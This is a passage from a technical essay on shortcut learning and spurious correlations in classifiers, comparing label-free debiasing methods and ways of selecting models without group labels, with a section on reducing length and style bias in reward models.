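| Wanted and flagged | 60 | 270 |
| Share of flagged features that are unwanted | 92% | 25% |

The rule is the same in both columns, and a flag triples the odds that a feature is unwanted, from 4 to 12 in the first collection and from 1/9 to 1/3 in the second. With these error rates, a flagged feature is more likely than not to be unwanted only if more than a quarter of the features in the collection are unwanted.

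The true contrast could be larger. If a network fails because of a shortcut, the wanted feature was probably hard to learn, so the rule should flag fewer wanted features in the first collection. If it flags 10% of wanted features in that collection and 60% in the random sample, the shares become 97% and 14%. Published benchmarks resemble the first collection because ordinary training visibly fails on them.

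A flag that is right a quarter of the time can still be useful. In the random sample, an investigator who inspects only the 360 flagged features will find 90 of the 100 unwanted ones. Correcting all 360 automatically is riskier, because it suppresses three wanted features for every unwanted one. It helps overall only if removing an unwanted feature does, on average, more than three times as much good as suppressing a wanted one does harm.

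Knowing that a dataset belongs in the first collection is knowledge of the task. Before Nam and colleagues tried their method on CelebA, they had found that hair colour correlates with gender and that networks use gender to predict it.

### Where the knowledge enters

People make several decisions that bear on which feature is wanted, even when the algorithm receives only images and class labels.

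Researchers can use knowledge of the task when they choose the dataset, even if the method receives no labels for the spurious feature. Nam and colleagues built a dataset called Biased Action Recognition from photographs of six actions, such as climbing, diving and fishing, that usually happen in a distinctive place. They paid crowd workers to check the place in each photograph. For fishing, the workers had to say whether the surface of a body of water was visible and draw a box around it. Photographs with the typical place went into the training set of 1,941 images, and the other 654 became the test set. Learning from Failure raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0% without place labels, but people had already decided that place was the bias and sorted every photograph accordingly.

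The way they sorted the pictures also makes the gain harder to interpret. The method assumes that the training set contains some bias-conflicting images, but this one should contain none apart from the workers' mistakes. Nam and colleagues credit the gain to extra training on relatively hard samples. Hard samples can help for reasons unrelated to place, so the gain is weaker evidence for the prior than it appears from the accuracy figures.

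The choice of architecture can reflect a more specific guess about which feature is spurious. Mucsányi and colleagues describe ReBias, a method that trains a deliberately restricted network alongside the final one and pushes their outputs towards statistical independence. For digits on coloured backgrounds, the restricted network used convolutions that cover one pixel at a time, so it could pick up colour but not shape. For actions in videos, it processed single frames, so it could not detect motion.

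When the colour matched the digit in 99.7% of the training images, ReBias raised accuracy on unbiased data from 33.4% to 64.2%. When the colour matched in 99.0% of them, ReBias reached an accuracy of 88.1%, slightly below the 89.1% of ordinary training. A one-pixel network would not help against a shortcut that involved shape, so whoever chose it had a good idea of what the shortcut was. If colour were the target, pushing for independence from that network would work against the task.

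Dagaev and colleagues make a similar choice when they decide how small their first network should be. They admit that no simple procedure guarantees a good choice, and that it depends partly on "one's beliefs about the structure of the world". The starting weights also matter. Nam and colleagues used a pretrained network for CelebA and for the action photographs, and the cats and dogs experiment showed that pretraining on photographs of objects can reverse which of two features is easier to learn. Designers who pick such a network make objects easier to learn, whether or not they intend to.

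Some methods require less judgement than others in choosing the settings for amplification and stopping. Nam and colleagues took their amplification constant of 0.7 from the paper that introduced their loss function, and designed their weighting formula without adjustable constants. This supports their claim that the method needs little human knowledge. Liu and colleagues do not amplify bias in the first network of Just Train Twice, so the training settings have to keep that network from learning too much. According to *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022), these settings need careful tuning on a validation set with group labels.

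Finally, people inspect what a method has flagged. Murali and colleagues trained networks to detect Covid-19 and pneumonia on chest X-rays, where most of the healthy and diseased images came from different sources. Many prediction depths fell within the first four layers, which the researchers found suspicious because both tasks are hard even for people. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, then showed that these layers relied on regions outside the lungs. The researchers judged the features spurious because both diseases mainly affect the lungs.

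That last step would not have worked for the collapsed lungs, where the heat maps highlighted chest drains. A drain is inside the chest, so its location does not show that it is a spurious feature, and the viewer has to know that doctors insert it as a treatment. Murali and colleagues say only that an early peak should raise suspicion, and the objections to automatic detection do not refute that claim.

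### Four meanings of "label-free"

A paper that calls its method label-free, or says that it needs no bias supervision, may mean any of these things:

1. The training samples have no group labels.
2. The validation samples, which researchers use to choose settings, have no group labels either.
3. Nobody has to name the bias.
4. The method assumes nothing about what unwanted features are like.

Liu and colleagues claim only the first. They say that group labels may be available for a much smaller validation set, and they use such labels to choose their settings. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) observe that methods that infer the training groups still need validation labels to specify which biases to address. Whoever supplies those labels must therefore have already identified the bias. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) also trains on the validation labels to estimate group labels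 for the other samples.

Zheng and colleagues say their method needs no group labels. It searches a trained network for features that lead it to predict the same class for samples from different classes, then retrains the last layer to stop relying on them. This replaces the assumption about how easily features are learned with the assumption that features shared in this way do not define a class. Suppose a network mistakes a crow for a cormorant because both are large and black. Those features belong to the bird itself, but the method could still treat them as a shortcut.

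The table compares what the main methods require. "Claimed" means that the entry is based on the paper's general statement that its method needs no such labels.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Named bias | Assumption about unwanted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| SSA | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes | Yes, through validation labels | An early network misclassifies their exceptions |
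| Learning from Failure | No | No | No | Easier to learn than the target |
| Small-network weights | No | No | No | Simple enough for a small network |
| Distance to centroids | No | No (claimed) | No | Stronger than the core feature |
| ShortcutProbe | No | No (claimed) | No | Shared by classes that the network confuses |

Every method here except group DRO is label-free in the first sense, and Learning from Failure can reasonably be called label-free in the first three. None of the methods that leave the bias unnamed is label-free in the fourth sense, as we would expect from the argument about two designers with the same data. Li and colleagues, who proposed the distance method, also accept that an unknown bias requires some assumption.

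Dagaev and colleagues list two apparent exceptions, methods that neither equate simple solutions with shortcuts nor require knowledge of the shortcut. The first, REPAIR, reweights training samples, but Nam and colleagues had to supply the digits' colours or the types of image corruption when they ran it. The second, DIBS, trains an ensemble of deliberately diverse models. One of them may use the wanted feature, but someone still has to identify which one does.

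### Naming the unwanted cue

Other work explicitly names the unwanted cue. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) tries to make a reward model depend less on the length and formatting of answers. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In public datasets of such pairs, the longer answer is marked as better 56–63% of the time, and reward models exaggerate this tendency.

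The researchers measure the problem with RM-Bench, a benchmark that contains each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The better answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the worse answer has it on the Hard split, and both answers have the same style on the Normal split. A model that relies on style therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

The method estimates how giving more weight to one training pair would change the loss on each split. This quantity, the susceptibility, is

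$$\chi = -\text{Cov}[\phi,\; \ell - L]$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on the split, $\ell$ the loss on the training pair and $L$ the average training loss. The covariance is taken over many slightly different versions of the trained network. If versions with a relatively low loss on the pair also tend to have a low loss on Hard, then $\chi$ is negative, and more weight on that pair should improve accuracy on Hard. Wang and colleagues calculate weights that should make the model better on Hard and worse on Easy, then retrain it.

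Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, narrowing the gap from 45 points to 17. The model came to rely less on style, but its overall accuracy at judging answers hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues stress that they define their target through benchmark losses and do not specify a bias directly. But the benchmark's splits identify the unwanted cue, because its creators produced them by rewriting answers in different styles. A developer who wanted to reward formatting could find the decision to treat style as unwanted and reverse it. With a learning-speed criterion, the choices of dataset, network and settings together determine which cue counts as unwanted.

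Retraining had side effects even though the cue had been named. The model did much worse on safety prompts that it should have favoured answering. Because the method gives every training pair its own weight, the researchers could trace the problem to a small class of pairs and confirm this with a further experiment. They then set separate targets for five categories of prompt. With these targets, accuracy on Hard rose by 10.2 points instead of 14.2 and overall accuracy rose by 1.7, but accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 4.3.

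## Choosing among trained models without group labels

A debiasing method produces a different network for each combination of its settings. In Just Train Twice, for example, the settings are the stopping time, upweighting factor, learning rate and regularization strength. Researchers usually choose among the networks by comparing them on a validation set, which is data held out of training. A method that trains without group labels can still depend on them for this choice.

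### Equal accuracy, different features

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with the same average accuracy on the validation set can behave very differently elsewhere. The obvious rule, keeping the model with the highest average accuracy, cannot separate such models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The model the designer gets then depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the samples.

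D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Pairs of networks disagreed on 16.0% of the ordinary images and on 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied settings and positions.

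The researchers found similar effects when they trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the starting weights for fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera. Accuracy varied more between the networks on photographs from a fifth type than on the standard test set. Two of the networks predicted probabilities about equally reliably on the four familiar types, but their reliability differed clearly on the fifth.

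D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model on the training source has to use the spurious feature. The pooled data of Lin and colleagues, in which colour matches the label in 85% of images and the digit in 75%, contain such a conflict when the digit is the core feature. A model that always follows colour then has higher validation accuracy than one that always follows the digit. By contrast, each half of a domino image predicts the label perfectly. When Murali and colleagues used halves of similar difficulty, networks with different starting weights relied on different halves. Average accuracy on more dominoes of the same kind could not distinguish those networks.

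D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour that an application requires. One test measures accuracy separately for each subgroup, as worst-group accuracy does. Another changes one aspect of an input, such as the background, and checks whether the output changes. A person must specify which subgroups matter for the first test, and which changes should not affect the output for the second.

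### How much the selection rule is worth

Liu and colleagues measured how much their results depended on group labels in the validation set. They chose the settings of three methods twice, once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy. CVaR DRO keeps shifting weight to the samples with the highest current loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

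| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

With settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, ERM reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Just Train Twice did worse than this when its own settings were chosen without group labels. Choosing them by worst-group accuracy instead raised its accuracy by 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA. These gains were larger than its advantage over ERM when both methods used that rule, which was 14.1 points on Waterbirds and 33.9 on CelebA.

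Average accuracy is a poor guide here because the worst group contributes so little to it. Just Train Twice had an average accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 97.3% for ERM, so selecting by average accuracy would have rejected the model with the higher worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularization and longer training. Both make it easier for the first network to fit the conflicting samples, but the method relies on that network misclassifying them.

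The results also qualify the claim that Learning from Failure needs no group labels. Nam and colleagues designed the method to have few settings to choose, but Liu and colleagues used group labels to choose them. That search produced the 78.0% on Waterbirds that Yang and colleagues repeat in their comparison.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) similarly report that group information matters most for selecting a model and much less during training. They compared elaborate methods with simply balancing the classes or groups by discarding or reweighting samples, and found balancing competitive with the best methods. Balancing also adds no settings to tune, which leaves fewer models to choose from.

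In the neighbouring field of domain generalization, researchers train on data from several sources, or domains, and test on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that an algorithm in this field is incomplete unless it comes with a selection rule. They built a testbed, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three selection rules. *SAND-mask* (2021), which uses the testbed, describes the rules:

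- **Training-domain validation** holds out 20% of the data from each training domain.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a separate model for each training domain, leaving that domain out of its training data.
- **Test-domain validation** uses data from the new domain itself, so it acts as an oracle.

The first rule resembles selecting by average validation accuracy. The second requires knowing each sample's domain, and the third requires labeled data from the intended use. Since carefully implemented ERM performed comparably to the other methods in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, a published gain over ERM is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers selected both models.

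### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy on any class. It requires only class labels. Zheng and colleagues select their models this way and credit the rule to work from 2023.

The rule may work when the worst group belongs to the worst class. In Liu and colleagues' CelebA results, ERM classified 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women correctly, and over 95% of each dark-haired group. Choosing a model that does better on blond faces may therefore help blond men too. But only 182 of the 3,056 blond faces in the validation set are men, so a gain of 10 points on blond men raises accuracy on the blond class by 0.6 points.

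The choice of model depends on what the validation set contains. For example, two models might both classify landbirds very well, so that waterbirds are the worst class for both. Model A relies mostly on the background and model B mostly on the bird. The table gives their accuracy on waterbirds in per cent.

| | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Whole class, 95% on water | Whole class, 50% on water |
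|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 50 | 95.6 | 74.0 |
| Model B | 92 | 88 | 91.8 | 90.0 |

Worst-class accuracy selects model A if the validation set has the same correlation as the training set, and model B if the backgrounds are balanced. The rule uses no group labels in either case, but someone had to know about the backgrounds to balance them. According to Yang and colleagues, the standard Waterbirds validation set is balanced by group, although the training set is not. Liu and colleagues describe using a balanced validation set as another way of relying on group information.

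This affects how to read Zheng and colleagues' 2025 comparison. They retrained an ordinary ERM network with each debiasing method on half of the validation set, and used the other half to select models by worst-class accuracy. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) normally retrains the last layer on group-balanced data, but they ran it with class labels instead. It reached 90.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, almost the same as the 90.8% of their own method, ShortcutProbe. If they used the standard validation set, DFR in effect trained on balanced backgrounds.

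On CelebA, where the validation set does contain the correlation, ShortcutProbe reached 83.4% and DFR 72.2%. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with groups defined by race and gender, ShortcutProbe reached 75.0%, DFR 72.7% and ERM 22.0%. These results are better evidence that a designer can select a useful model without group labels.

The comparison with Just Train Twice is less convincing. Zheng and colleagues list it at 86.7% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues had reported the same figures, but they selected the Waterbirds model by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and the CelebA model by average accuracy. If the newer table repeats the old figures, it mixes two selection rules. On CelebA, ShortcutProbe leads the model chosen by average accuracy by 42.8 points and the one chosen with group labels by 2.3 points.

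In a more recent study, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that take a network's activations as input. They chose the regularization strength from 24 values by class-balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies. Only 13 of the 254 waterbirds in their Waterbirds validation set were on land, so balanced backgrounds could not have helped the selection.

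Holstege and colleagues also compared selection rules for NeuronTune, a method that discards some of a network's features and needs no group labels. Selecting models by class-balanced accuracy gave better results than using a criterion that NeuronTune's creators had designed for the purpose. For DFR and a related method, however, Holstege and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy. Their results show how much whitening changes each method, but ranking the methods would again mean comparing models chosen by different rules.

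### Groups inferred from mistakes

A more ambitious substitute for group labels is to infer the groups. A designer could train a network briefly, split the validation set into the images it classifies correctly and those it misclassifies, and select the final model by its accuracy on whichever part it does worse on.

Liu and colleagues' analysis of their error sets suggests how well this might work. On CelebA, the error set contained 94.7% of the blond men in the training data, but they made up only 9.4% of the set. On MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, it contained 67.1% of the worst group, which made up 2.2% of the set. If a model's accuracy on these groups fell by 50 points, its accuracy on the whole error set would fall by 4.7 points on CelebA and 1.1 points on MultiNLI. Differences in accuracy on the other samples could easily hide such a drop. Liu and colleagues had also tuned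 their first network with group labels, and the error sets might have been worse without that tuning.

Yang and colleagues examined which attributes in CelebA best explained the groups that several methods inferred. The groups inferred by Just Train Twice and by EIIL, which infers environments from a reference network, best matched hair colour, which is the class label. Selecting models by their accuracy on such groups would be much like using worst-class accuracy. The groups inferred by SPARE, which clusters a network's early outputs, matched gender more closely.

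Pezeshki and colleagues' method, XRM, instead trains one network on each half of the training data and records the cross-mistakes, meaning those each network makes on the other's half. Neither network can have memorized the samples it is tested on, so XRM depends less on early stopping than Just Train Twice, whose error set can become empty if the first network trains for too long. But cross-mistakes still include mislabeled samples and unusual members of a class, and they separate the right groups only if the shortcut is what the two networks have in common.

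Yang and colleagues say that SPARE can work without a validation set with group labels, but in their benchmark experiments they used one to decide when to cluster. They clustered the validation images during training and chose the epoch at which the clusters best recovered the true groups, measured by the lowest recall of any group. The labels had little effect on this choice because the only candidates were the first one or two epochs. They chose the first epoch for CelebA and the second for the other three datasets. They say that competing methods have to search from epoch 1 to epoch 60.

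Theory thus removed most of the need for validation labels by narrowing the search. But this approach assumes that the network learns the shortcut within that window. The staircase data of Qiu and colleagues and the slowly learned background in Lim and colleagues' version of Waterbirds show how that assumption can fail.

Yang and colleagues inspected early clusters by eye and found the green-leaf shortcut in ImageNet. They then labeled the backgrounds of the insect and frog pictures by hand and used these labels to tune the competing methods. Even with this tuning, Just Train Twice scored 75.0% on insects without green leaves, compared with 91.7% for ERM, although it improved on the frogs. EIIL scored 69.2% on the minority group of frogs, compared with 80.8% for ERM. SPARE improved on both groups and lost 0.6 points of average accuracy. Tuning with group labels therefore does not guarantee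 success, at least when a method infers its training groups badly.

### Preferring the harder feature

The rules based on early mistakes all favour models that succeed where an early network fails. If the early network learned the feature that the designer wants, these rules select the wrong model.

For example, suppose that in the pooled data of Lin and colleagues, one candidate model follows the digit, the other follows colour, and the early network has learned colour. The early network's mistakes then separate the 15% of validation images whose colour doesn't match the label from the 85% whose colour does.

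| Model | Colour matches (85%) | Colour doesn't match (15%) | Worse part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows colour | 100% | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Follows the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Selecting by the worse inferred group always picks the model that relies on the digit, and selecting by the average always picks the one that relies on colour, regardless of which feature is core. If colour is core and the digit matches the label only 10% of the time in a new environment, the first rule selects a model with 10% accuracy there and rejects one with 85%. The same error occurred with EIIL on MCOLOR, the dataset in which colour was the core feature.

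Holstege and colleagues weaken the preference for easy features without reversing it. Regularization penalizes large weights, so a linear probe can use a feature more cheaply if the feature varies a lot between images. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the activations along direction $k$ (an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix), and let $v_k$ measure how strongly the probe's output depends on that direction. The penalty is then proportional to

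$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird a variance of 1, the penalty for relying on the bird is 25 times the penalty for relying equally on the background. Whitening makes the two penalties equal by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.

In their model of the data, the core feature always agrees with the label apart from some noise, and the spurious feature agrees with it in 90% of the samples but is five times as large. According to their limit theorem, at the noise level they used, the core feature contributes about 46 times as much to the whitened probe's output as the spurious one. The factor of five cancels out, so a wanted feature would likewise keep its influence if it were the larger one, provided that it was still the better predictor.

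On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference, although the probe came to rely on features that were much less simple. Holstege and colleagues measure simplicity by the variance of a probe's output divided by the squared length of its weight vector. A low score evidently does not make a model robust, so choosing the model with the lowest score would be a poor selection rule. They acknowledge that their approach assumes that simple features are spurious, and suggest that negation words in MultiNLI may be neither simple nor irrelevant to how two sentences are related.

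### Five labeled disagreements

If two designers want different features, no rule computed from the training run alone can select the right model for both. But a designer can add information after training, and very little is needed to choose between two models.

Suppose that a task has two classes, that models A and B disagree on a share $d$ of the inputs, and that A is right on a share $p$ of those disagreements. On all other inputs they give the same answer, so

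$$\text{accuracy}(A) - \text{accuracy}(B) = d\,(2p - 1)$$

Only inputs on which the two models disagree help a designer choose between them. The designer can find these inputs without labels by running both models on new data, and then needs to label only a few of them.

If A is right on 90% of the disagreements and the designer labels five at random, the probability that A wins the majority is

$$0.9^5 + 5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.991$$

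The table gives this probability for other cases.

| Disagreements on which A is right | 1 label | 5 labels | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If the better model is right on 60% of the disagreements, the test would need about 130 labels to pick it with 99% probability. Wrong labels also weaken the test. If one label in ten is wrong, a model that is right on 90% of the disagreements will seem right on 82% of them, and a test with five labels will pick it about 96% of the time.

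These are ordinary class labels. Unlike someone who annotates groups, the designer doesn't have to name the shortcut or even suspect what it is.

### Where the disagreements come from

The inputs used to choose between models must come from the setting where the chosen model will be used. In Lin and colleagues' pooled data, a model that follows the digit and one that follows colour disagree on 32.5% of the images, and the colour model is right on 65% of these. Choosing whichever model is right more often on five labeled disagreements from the pool would therefore select the colour model 77% of the time, regardless of which feature was core.

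In the new environment, the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time. If the digit is the core feature, the models disagree on 70% of the images, and the digit model is right on 96% of those. If colour is the core feature, they disagree on 78%, and the colour model is right on 98% of those. In both cases, labelling five of the images they disagree on would be enough to pick the right model more than 99.9% of the time.

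The ecologist who wants to classify habitats and someone who wants to classify birds could use the same method with the same candidate models. Both would label pictures on which a bird model and a background model disagree, such as a gull in a forest. Their labels would differ, so they would choose different models. The dominoes training images contain no such conflicts, so the designer would have to find or make a few images whose halves indicate different classes.

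Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a small number of validation images can suffice in practice too, although they used group labels. On CelebA, they cut the validation set to a twentieth, or 993 images, which would include about nine blond men. Just Train Twice still reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 81.1% with the full set. On Waterbirds, accuracy held up at 86.9% with 119 validation images but fell to 76.0% with about 60. With so few images spread over four groups, one or two can change the ranking of the models.

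### What the candidates must be like

A few labels can identify a good model only if the candidates include one, and they work best when the candidates use different features. The 50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet images, but their accuracies on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. Two networks whose accuracies differ by 0.4 points will be right almost equally often on the images where they disagree, so choosing between them with five labels is little better than chance.

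It therefore makes sense to train models to disagree before choosing between them. Lee and colleagues named their method, Diversify and Disambiguate, after these two steps. Methods based on learning speed can also supply models that disagree. A designer could keep an ERM model alongside one from Learning from Failure or SPARE, without deciding in advance whether the feature learned first is the unwanted one. If that feature is the wanted one, the ERM model should do better on the labelled examples. The designer then uses learning speed only to produce a candidate model, and wastes some computing time and a few labels if the method's assumption about the first feature is wrong.

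The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. A knockout tournament between 16 models has 15 matches over four rounds, so if the designer labels five new disagreements per match, it needs at most 75 labels. If the best model is right on 90% of its disagreements with each opponent, it wins about 97% of the time.

If none of the candidates relies on the core feature but one has learned to represent it, the designer can retrain that model's last layer. This takes more labels than choosing between two finished models, because there are many weights to set, but it can take far fewer than training a whole network with group labels. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, DFR retrained the last layer on group-balanced subsets of the training data. A balanced subset of Waterbirds can hold at most 224 images, because the smallest of the four groups has 56. DFR reached a worst-group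 accuracy of 90.4%, and group DRO reached 89.9% with group labels on all 4,795 images.

On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, the smallest groups contain only 10 images each, so a balanced subset of the eight groups has at most 80 images. DFR reached 44.5% there, while group DRO reached 75.2%. LaBonte and colleagues studied how to retrain the last layer with fewer annotations. Holstege and colleagues draw on that work when they balance their probes by class, which requires no group labels.
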